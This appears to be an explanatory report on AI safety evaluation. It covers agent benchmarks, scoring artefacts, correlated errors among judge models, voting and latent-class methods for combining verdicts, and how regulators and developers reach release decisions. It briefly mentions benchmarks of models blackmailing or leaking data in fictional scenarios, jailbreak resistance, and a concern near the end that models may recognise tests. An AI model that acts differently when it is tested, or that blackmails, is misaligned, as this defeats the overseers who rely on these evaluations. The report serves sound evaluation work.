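### Four benchmarks for agents

In a 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues examined whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents could substitute for one another. They ran R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, though only five models completed AgentDojo. They measured capability as the average of scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

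On R-Judge, the link with capability depends on the scoring formula. The table gives the correlation with MMLU for four ways of scoring the same answers, and the score of a program that calls every record unsafe:

| Score | Correlation with MMLU | "Always unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.690 |
| Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Share of unsafe records caught | 0.40 | 1 |
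| Share of safe records cleared | 0.16 | 0 |

OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the safe records, more than any other model in the main comparison, but its F1 was 0.702. A developer choosing models by F1 would see almost no difference between o3-mini and a program that ignores its input.

The correlation between the share of safe records cleared on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm changed from −0.64 with seven models to +0.02 with 18. With seven models, it looked as if those that raised fewer false alarms were also more willing to do harm. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would give correlations that large about as often. Even the correlation for 18 models is unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models are left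 out.

The audit also compared capability with three outcomes outside the four benchmarks:

| Outcome | Original models | Expanded panel |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

Capability correlated with success at ordinary tasks but had no consistent relation to safety. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. None of the safety benchmarks predicted task success once the researchers adjusted for capability, though the panel was too small to rule out a moderate link.

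The clearest sign of a shared property was the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, based on 19 models. R-Judge and InjecAgent correlated much more weakly with the jailbreak test, at −0.11 and +0.21. AgentHarm scores were unrelated to answering harmless requests (0.01), so the models that did well were not simply refusing everything. A shared OpenAI judge doesn't explain most of the 0.72 correlation either, because it was still 0.67 when a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini replaced the AgentHarm score.

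The result depends on which models could complete AgentHarm. Two models with jailbreak scores had no valid AgentHarm result. Whatever scores those two might have received, the correlation stays above 0.45, but in the worst cases its interval includes zero.

### Confounding, causation and test artefacts

A correlation between safety and capability can be a test artefact if capability changes the score without changing the behaviour the benchmark is meant to measure. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated at 0.55 with capability. Llama 3.1 8B produced 116 valid outputs on 300 items. Its safety score is 32% if invalid outputs are ignored, 12% if they count as successful attacks and 74% if they count as safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 297 valid outputs, scores between 70% and 71% under all three rules. Llama therefore looks safer than Gemini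 only if invalid outputs count as safe.

Scoring artefacts can make weak models look either safer or less safe than they are. AgentHarm makes them look safer by counting failed attempts as safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe an error in the other direction in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained small models on narrow tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

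Capability and safety can be correlated because something else affects both, which is called confounding. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between MMLU accuracy and attack success, so attacks worked less often where general ability was higher. But some models and languages may score better on both without one causing the other. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model was no safer in languages where it was unusually capable. General ability may still have an effect, because subtracting each model's average also removes any benefit from being more capable in every language.

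The developer's training methods are another possible confounder. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found that families kept similar refusal patterns across sizes and generations. Llama models tended to refuse too much, while DeepSeek and Qwen models tended to comply too much. Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training shapes these patterns more than architecture does. Wang and colleagues found that safety varied widely between companies even after adjusting for capability. Within companies, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from −1.00 for Mistral to +0.71 for Anthropic. These figures are very uncertain because each company had only four or five models, but they provide no evidence that capability has the same effect at every company.

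Capability may also cause safer behaviour. A model has to understand a record of an agent's actions to notice that something dangerous happened, so reading ability is part of what R-Judge should measure. An experiment that raised one model's capability and left its other training alone would be better evidence than a comparison of different models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues came close to this. As training continued, accuracy on the new task rose in nearly all of their models. Harmful replies generally became more common at first and then declined, and the two largest models ended at about their starting rates. This suggests that capability doesn't simply make models safer, but the training covered narrow skills and may have directly changed how readily the models refuse requests.

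Whether to adjust a safety score for capability depends on why the two are correlated. Removing the part of the score that capability predicts makes it more accurate if the correlation comes from confounding or an artefact, but removes real differences in safety if capability prevents harm. It is better to report the raw and adjusted results together and to name the capability tests used for the adjustment. Wang and colleagues adjusted only for static knowledge, so their adjusted scores could still correlate with skill at using tools.

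Whether a result counts as an artefact also depends on the claim. A model's failure to complete harmful tasks on AgentHarm is relevant evidence of safety if the claim is about how much harm the model could do today. The same failures are misleading as evidence that its safety training worked, because a more capable successor with the same training might succeed. The successor might also have more dangerous knowledge, as the WMDP results suggest, so Ren and colleagues warn that gains in truthfulness and similar properties don't mean overall risk has fallen.

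## How should a release decision combine conflicting verdicts?

How to combine conflicting verdicts depends on why they conflict. Averaging makes sense if two tools differ only by chance, but not if one has a bug or they measure different properties. When several tools test for the same property, the best voting rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. How much confidence a clean result justifies depends on how often the tools make the same mistakes.

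### Finding the cause of the conflict

Five causes cover most of the disagreements described so far, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | How to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in a tool | Run the tool on cases with known answers | Repair it and rerun the test |
| Noise | Compare the gap with the margin of error | Pool the results or collect more |
| Different definitions | Apply both formulas to the same outputs | Choose a definition before seeing the scores |
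| Different properties | Correlate the scores with each other and with other measures | Set a separate threshold for each property |
| One-sided evidence | Ask whether a pass proves as much as a failure | Keep the worst valid result |

It is best to look for defects first, because a broken tool can produce the same disagreements as any of the other causes. A tester can run each tool on a few obvious refusals and a few obviously harmful replies, and read some of the cases on which the tools disagree. Garak's default judge for the Misleading category, which agreed with a stronger judge on 2% of replies, would fail such a check within minutes.

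Noise is easy to mistake for a real conflict when scores are close to a threshold. Suppose a developer accepts up to 10% unsafe replies, and two tools find 12 and 22 unsafe replies out of 200 each. The model passes one test and fails the other, but the gap of 5 percentage points is only 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain it. If the tools use similar prompts and the same judge, the developer can pool the results to get 8.5% unsafe replies, with a 95% interval from 6% to 12%. The interval includes the 10% limit, so the developer needs to test more prompts.

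When two judges mark the same replies, the direction of their disagreements can indicate whether they apply the same standard. Suppose they disagree on 30 replies, and the same judge is stricter on 28 of them. If they applied the same standard and differed only by chance, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million. One judge probably has a defect, or the two define harm differently.

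More data can't settle a conflict between definitions. Some fairness definitions can't all hold at once, so a developer who requires a model to satisfy every one may never release it. If the developer instead chooses a definition after seeing the scores, they can pick one that the model passes.

If the tools measure different properties, the model should have to pass each test, because being fair doesn't make up for being easy to attack. But each extra test makes it more likely that a good model fails by mistake. If four tests each wrongly fail 5% of good models and their errors are independent, about 19% of good models would fail at least one.

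A valid attack on an image classifier shows a weakness even if other tools' attacks fail, so a release decision should count every valid success that any tool finds. The same rule is risky with language-model judges, because taking the worst result from ten judges would also include all their false alarms.

### Three voting rules

Suppose three tools test for the same property, and each catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three miss an unsafe model is $0.2^3 = 0.008$. Blocking every model that at least one tool flags therefore catches 99.2% of unsafe models. But a safe model passes all three tools only $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of the time, so this rule also blocks 27.1% of safe models.

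A majority rule blocks a model if at least two tools flag it. It catches

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

of unsafe models, and the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 2.8% of safe models wrongly blocked. Requiring all three flags catches $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ and wrongly blocks 0.1%.

Now suppose the tools share some of their mistakes. Half the time they all return the same verdict, with the accuracy of a single tool, and the rest of the time their verdicts are independent. Each error rate is then halfway between the single-tool rate and the independent rate. Blocking on any flag catches a share of unsafe models equal to $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.992 = 0.896$.

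| Rule | Unsafe models caught, independent errors | Safe models blocked, independent errors | Unsafe models caught, shared errors | Safe models blocked, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Block on any flag | 99.2% | 27.1% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| Block on a majority | 89.6% | 2.8% | 84.8% | 6.4% |
| Block only if all three flag | 51.2% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 5.1% |

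When the tools share errors, 10.4% of unsafe models pass all three instead of 0.8%. The majority rule also performs worse, though it still beats a single tool on both counts.

### How often tools share mistakes

In this example, the correlation between two tools' errors is 0.5, among both safe and unsafe models. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for whole toolkits, but researchers have measured it for language models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two replies was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

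A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The three tools above are equivalent to $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 1.5$ independent tools. If the average correlation $\bar\rho$ stays the same, adding more tools can't raise the effective number above $1/\bar\rho$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some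 of these "errors" may be defensible. But on a different task with more clear-cut answers, the judges were still equivalent to only 2.0 independent ones.

Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent judges. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different developers. Greater independence also helps little if the added judges are much less accurate. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open-weight judges to six leading ones. The enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, but the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3% without the others.

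The effective number measures how precisely the panel's average error rate is known, not how often its majority is right. Hossain and colleagues showed this by reversing some reference answers so that a group of judges with a common weakness was wrong together. The majority became less reliable, but the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 because the correlation between the judges' votes fell.

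A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single judge. When Erez and colleagues combined three language-model judges of Garak's attacks, the majority agreed with their verifier on 88.1% of replies, while the best single judge agreed on 89.3%. On attacks that try to extract memorised text, the best judge scored 79%, but the majority scored only 64% because the other two judges were much worse. On another category, the majority scored higher than all three. The choice between a majority vote and a single judge therefore needs testing on labelled examples from the task.

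### Choosing a rule from the costs

Let $\pi$ be the chance that a model is unsafe before any tests, $C_m$ the cost of releasing an unsafe model, and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a safe one. If a rule catches a share $S$ of unsafe models and wrongly blocks a share $F$ of safe ones, its expected cost is

$$\pi(1-S)\,C_m + (1-\pi)F\,C_b$$

With independent errors, switching from a majority rule to blocking on any flag catches another 9.6% of unsafe models and blocks another 24.3% of safe ones. The switch is worthwhile if $0.096\,\pi C_m$ exceeds $0.243\,(1-\pi)C_b$, or

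$$\frac{C_m}{C_b} > 2.53 \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 10% of models are unsafe, the developer should block a model that any of the three toolkits flags when releasing an unsafe model is more than about 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. If 30% are unsafe, the threshold falls to about 6 times. The share of unsafe models is hard to estimate, but people who disagree about whether it is 10% or 30% can still agree on this rule if they think releasing an unsafe model is more than 23 times as bad. At 10%, blocking only when all three toolkits flag a model is better than the majority rule only if blocking a safe model is at least 1.6 times as bad as releasing an unsafe one.

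Shared errors can change how much evidence each result adds. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Tools that flag the model | Likelihood ratio, independent errors | Likelihood ratio, shared errors |
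|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| One | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two | 14 | 14 |
| Three | 512 | 13 |

Shared errors make a unanimous vote weaker evidence. With a 10% prior probability of being unsafe, a model that no tool flags has a 0.12% chance of being unsafe if the errors are independent, and a 1.4% chance if they are shared. The threshold of 23 stays the same because, in this example, the tools split only when they answer independently, so shared errors do not affect the evidence from a split vote.

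If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe one, a developer should release a model only if its chance of being unsafe is below about 1%. Clean results from all three tools would put the chance below that threshold if the tools' errors were independent, but not if the tools tended to make the same errors. A fourth tool of the same kind would help little, so the developer needs a different kind of test.

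Many gates have a third option, which is to send the case to a human reviewer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) derives a rule for when to act without one. If a wrong action costs $C_e$ and a review costs $C_r$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-c)\,C_e$, where $c$ is the probability of being right. Acting is cheaper when

$$c > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a review carries a loss of 0.5 and a wrongful release a loss of 100, the developer should release without review only if the model is at least 99.5% likely to be safe. This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A developer who assumed independent errors would calculate a 99.88% chance that the model with no flags is safe and skip the review, but the true chance is 98.6%, so the model should be reviewed.

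### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

All these calculations require the tools' error rates, which are hard to measure when nobody knows which models or replies are really unsafe. Medicine has the same problem with diseases that no test detects perfectly. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. Statisticians call this a latent-class method because it treats the truth as a hidden category.

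Suppose several judges mark the same replies. Let $t_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ flags a reply and 0 if it doesn't, and let $S_j$ and $F_j$ be the shares of unsafe and safe replies that it flags. If a share $\pi$ of replies is unsafe and the judges' errors are independent, the probability of a given pattern of flags is

$$P(t) = \pi \prod_j S_j^{t_j}(1-S_j)^{1-t_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_j F_j^{t_j}(1-F_j)^{1-t_j}$$

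The method looks for the values that make the observed patterns most likely. Three judges can produce eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, since each judge has two rates and $\pi$ is also unknown. With two judges, the data supply only three numbers for five unknowns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) explains that three judges are therefore the minimum without further assumptions.

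The usual procedure starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating each judge's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each reply is unsafe. If 20% of replies are unsafe and the judges are like the tools above, a reply with two flags has a 78% chance of being unsafe, so it counts as 0.78 of an unsafe reply and 0.22 of a safe one. The procedure recalculates the error rates from these fractions and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

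Walter and Irwig applied the method to three doctors who had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Judged against the majority opinion, the doctors missed 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The latent-class estimates were 24%, 36% and 25%. Treating the majority as the truth makes each doctor look more accurate, because each doctor's own vote counts toward the majority. But the latent-class estimates had standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because so few of the men had the condition.

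*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) makes up for the shortage of data from only two tests by using two populations with different disease prevalences. Each population supplies three numbers, for a total of six. If the error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. The equations have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped, so one must also assume that the tests are better than chance.

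Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients whose infection had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The estimates are close to these figures, but the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, so the check isn't fully independent. Hui and Walter also justify the assumption that the tests' errors are independent with the example of an X-ray and a blood test, which have less in common than two skin tests.

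An AI developer could imitate the design with replies from two models, one with safety training and one without. Each judge would then need to have the same error rates on both models' replies, which is doubtful. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so we can't assume in general that its error rates on one agent hold for another.

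### How shared errors mislead latent-class methods

The more serious problem is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose three judges have the rates used above and give a common answer half the time, and 20% of replies are unsafe. Solving the latent-class equations for these judges gives:

| | True value | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 20% | 21.9% |
| Unsafe replies that each judge catches | 80% | 92.1% |
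| Safe replies that each judge flags | 10% | 4.9% |
| Unsafe replies among those with no flags | 3.1% | 0.016% |

The method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, so shared mistakes raise its estimates of the judges' accuracy. The last row matters most for a release decision, and its estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 200. With three judges, the wrong estimates reproduce all eight patterns exactly, so no test of fit can detect the error, even with more data.

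A fourth judge makes such checks possible, but they are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which shared errors on sick patients. Assuming that all the tests' errors were independent typically added 9 percentage points, and sometimes nearly 40, to the estimated share of sick patients those two tests caught. A common diagnostic plot identified the right pair in only 12% of the datasets and pointed to the other two tests, whose errors were independent, in 65%.

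Shared errors are likely even among tests that work differently, because some cases are harder than others. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues give the example of a mild infection, which many kinds of test will miss. A subtly harmful reply may have the same effect on AI judges. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for dependence between tests' errors even when researchers aren't sure it exists, since doing so reduces precision only slightly. But these models have more unknowns, so they need more judges or stronger assumptions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and warns that dependence among language models rarely follows neat groups.

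With Kohli's judges, the original method was less accurate than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Neither this method nor weighting the judges by their known accuracy recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Labelling a random sample by hand is usually safer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's error rates from such a sample and uses them to correct the judge's score on the rest. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a hand-labelled sample with a larger set labelled only by a judge to test whether a model's rate of unsafe replies exceeds a limit. The hand-labelled sample should come from the model under review.

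The precision of a judge's estimated miss rate depends on the number of unsafe replies in the sample. If a judge misses 20 of 100 unsafe replies, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 13% to 29%. Finding 100 unsafe replies requires labeling about 500 replies if 20% are unsafe, and about 10,000 if 1% are. The problem is worse for whole models, because a panel of 50 models contains only five unsafe ones if 10% are unsafe, too few to estimate any toolkit's miss rate.

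The same sample can show which voting rule works best. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples per task to choose between a plain majority and three more elaborate rules. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, they chose the plain majority every time.

### Weighted composites

Some frameworks combine different properties into one number. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, calculate 21 metrics of explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, average them within each of the four areas, and average the four results into a "Responsibility Score". These are their scores for three kinds of neural network trained on German credit data, with a last row recalculated without sustainability:

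| | Multilayer perceptron | Tabular ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Robustness | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Sustainability | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility Score | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average without sustainability | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The ResNet has a higher overall score than the transformer only because of its sustainability score. The transformer is more explainable, fairer and more robust. Three of the four sustainability metrics measure the network's size or number of calculations, and two of those are almost identical, so the score counts much the same thing several times. The score also depends on which models are compared, because each metric is scaled to the highest value among them.

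The average also obscures a more worrying result, the ResNet's score of 0.00 on loss sensitivity, which measures how quickly a model's error grows when its inputs change slightly. This metric makes up a third of the robustness score and therefore a twelfth of the total, so even a perfect result would have raised the total only from 0.75 to 0.83. A simple attack lowered the model's accuracy by only 4 percentage points, so the zero doesn't prove that the model is easy to attack. But someone should find out why the two metrics conflict, and a buyer who saw only the 0.75 wouldn't know that they do. Nguyen and Do themselves consider the four separate scores more informative than the total.

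A weighted sum is defensible when a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another and the weights reflect by how much. Expected harm is the best example. Suppose that in 1,000 replies, model A makes 40 minor errors and 1 grave one, while model B makes 10 minor errors and 3 grave ones. B makes fewer errors in total, 13 to A's 41. But if a grave error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, A is safer, with a total harm of 140 to B's 310.

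The weights then have to come from evidence about harm, which benchmarks rarely provide. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 gave a principled reason for the levels they used. Averaging is also defensible when the scores are noisy measurements of the same property and their errors are mostly independent.

Even a good composite shouldn't be able to outweigh a serious failure. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes a rule for software releases that separates the two. If $g_k$ is 1 when mandatory condition $k$ holds, $q$ is a quality score and $\theta$ is its threshold, then

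$$\text{Accept} = (g_1 \wedge g_2 \wedge \cdots) \wedge (q \ge \theta)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". A model that fails one mandatory condition is out, whatever its quality score.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) refines this for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A failure on a metric can block the release, send it to a human reviewer or just be recorded. An item that no metric could score is marked "not evaluable" and also leads to review, so a crashed test doesn't count as a pass. One blocked item blocks the whole release, which suits metrics that almost never raise false alarms. With 500 items and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per item, the rule would block a flawless system 92% of the time.

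### Voting on properties or on verdicts

Majority voting has another complication when several tools each assess more than one property. Suppose a company releases a model only if it is both robust and fair, and three toolkits assess both:

| Toolkit | Robust? | Fair? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most toolkits rate the model robust and most rate it fair, but most recommend against releasing it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Each toolkit's verdicts are logically consistent, and the dilemma can arise whenever a group votes on a conclusion that depends on several separate questions.

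The two ways of voting have different error rates. Suppose each toolkit is right about each property 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. Voting on each property releases 80% ($0.896^2$) of the models that are both robust and fair, while voting on the verdicts releases 70%. But voting on each property also releases 9.3% of the models that have only one of the two properties, compared with 6.9% for voting on the verdicts.

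Voting on the verdicts is therefore slightly safer in this example, but voting on each property is usually the better design because it shows the developer what to fix and allows a different rule for each property. A company that wants to be stricter can block a release on any robustness flag and still use a majority vote for fairness. It should choose its method before testing, because otherwise it could pick whichever one allows the release.

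### A worked gate

Consider a lender that wants to release one credit model. It sets three mandatory conditions in advance and requires the whole 95% interval to be within each limit:

- Applicants who misstate their details by up to 5% can reverse no more than 8% of rejections.
- Among people who would repay, approval rates for two groups differ by less than 10 percentage points.
- Changing only the postcode alters fewer than 0.5% of decisions.

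It also plans to send the model to a reviewer if one group's overall approval rate is less than 80% of the other's. The tests then produce a conflict on every property:

| Property | Result that suggests a pass | Result that suggests a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tool A reverses 60 of 1,000 rejections | Tool B reverses 90 of the same 1,000 |
| Fairness | Among people who would repay, the model approves 80% of one group and 77% of the other | Overall, it approves 48% of one group and 36% of the other |
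| Explanation | SHAP leaves postcode out of the top five features | LIME includes it |

For robustness, the lender first looks for defects. It excludes 30 of Tool B's successes because they changed the applicant's date of birth, which the lender checks against an identity document. Each tool then has 60 valid successes, and either result alone would pass. But both tools succeeded on only 20 of the same applications, so together they reversed 100 rejections. That is 10%, with an interval from 8.3% to 12.0%, so the model fails.

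The fairness results differ because they use different definitions. Under the definition the lender chose in advance, the gap is 3 percentage points. With 2,000 people who would repay in the first group and 400 in the second, the interval runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the model passes. The ratio of overall approval rates is 0.75, which sends the model to the reviewer but doesn't block the release.

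The lender changes only the postcode in 2,000 applications instead of choosing between SHAP and LIME. Three decisions change, or 0.15%, with an upper limit of about 0.44%, so the model passes. Other features may still reveal where an applicant lives.

The lender should block the release because the model failed the robustness test. A composite score might have led to the opposite decision. The model resisted attack on 90% of the rejections, came within 3 points of equal approval rates and kept 99.85% of its decisions when the postcode changed, so a simple average of the three results would be about 96%.

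Most of the successful attacks overstated income, so the lender starts checking incomes against bank records. It reruns both attack tools on 1,000 new rejections without letting them change income, and together they reverse 45. The interval is now 3.4% to 6.0%, which passes. Because verified incomes may differ from stated ones, the lender also has to repeat the fairness and postcode tests.

If the model passes those checks again, the reviewer still has to consider the gap in overall approval rates. If another model predicts repayment equally well with a smaller gap, the lender should submit that one for release review instead.

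## What do developers, regulators and outside evaluators do when findings conflict?

Developers, regulators and outside evaluators mostly settle conflicting findings by judgment. Some procedures require a developer to set its metrics and thresholds before testing, but few specify what happens if two valid tests disagree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the final decision to their own executives or committees. Outside evaluators sometimes reach the same verdict as a developer for different reasons, which can matter for the next model.

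### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify is an open-source toolkit for testing models' fairness, explainability and robustness. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit*, the toolkit is for "traditional" models, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will default. Its explainability tests include SHAP and accumulated local effects (ALE), which plots how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. MinBZK's *AI Verify technical tests*, notes from a Dutch government project, lists both SHAP and ALE as ready to use, along with fairness metrics. Users can also add their own tests, so two companies that have both used AI Verify may have run different tests.

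The AI Verify toolkit doesn't define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). If a model does well on one fairness metric and badly on another, the company sees both results and decides for itself. The AI Verify Foundation notes that one group of fairness tests, Veritas, shows the trade-offs at different decision thresholds. A lender could see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a cut-off that narrows the gap between two groups, but it would still have to decide whether the smaller gap justifies the loss.

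AI Verify also has checklists of good practice. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes 85 criteria in 11 checklists, and the toolkit tracks how many a company has completed. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 17 checks for safety, 10 for robustness, 6 for fairness and 1 for explainability. The checklists record what the company did rather than how well the model performed, so a company can complete them all and still have a model with conflicting test results.

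The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* specifies that only unmodified reports from the toolkit count as AI Verify reports. A company therefore can't delete a bad result and still call the report an AI Verify report, but the rule doesn't stop it from trying several metrics first and generating the report with the most flattering one.

### Legal requirements and official guidance

The EU's AI Act goes further on choosing metrics. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them. A provider that chose equal true positive rates before testing would have trouble justifying a switch to predictive parity afterwards. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but if the provider chose both metrics and the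 model met only one, the Act has no rule for which should take priority. Most providers assess their own compliance, so they would be the first to decide.

Technical standards were supposed to fill in such details, but the European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

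The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a rule for conflicts. It asks developers to define measurable tiers of risk in advance and to leave a safety margin for flaws in their evaluations. For example, a developer might set its limit at 60% on a test of dangerous capability, with a margin of 15 points, and then get 50% on one version of the test and 40% on another. Both scores are under the limit, but the 50% score is inside the margin, so the developer can't simply treat the model as safe. It still has to decide which version to trust.

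American guidance is mostly voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, asks organisations to choose and document their metrics, and acknowledges that fairness, explainability and robustness can conflict. It deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A White House plan in July 2025 called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but removing them wouldn't change how the framework treats conflicting results.

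The 1978 US hiring guidelines behind the four-fifths rule include a rule for cases where the ratio of selection rates and a significance test disagree. A ratio above 0.8 could still count as adverse impact if the difference was both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.8 might not if it came from small numbers and wasn't statistically significant. This is more specific than anything in the NIST framework, probably because the guidelines cover one kind of decision and two well-understood measures. However, an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcement in disparate-impact cases.

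The British government has taken the flexible approach for its own AI systems. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) presents a framework whose core attributes include fairness, explainability and robustness, and recognises that there is no single way to test AI.

### How three developers reach one decision

The leading developers' safety frameworks are mainly about severe harms, such as large cyberattacks, and not about fairness or explainability. Each combines many evaluations into a decision about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are adequate:

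| Framework | How evaluations enter the decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Automated tests signal that a model may have crossed a threshold, and experts examine it further | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Early-warning tests show whether a model may be near a "critical capability level", and a written safety case follows if it reaches one | Corporate governance bodies |
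| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | A periodic risk report combines evaluations and other evidence into an argument about overall risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 version |

All three describe dangerous capabilities in advance, but none provides a formula for deciding whether mixed evidence shows that a model has them.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, has eight main claims. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and direct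 tests of their alignment. According to Anthropic's headings, each line suggests only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

The four add much less if they could all be wrong for the same reason, as with judges that share mistakes. One possible common cause, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

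### METR's reviews of Anthropic

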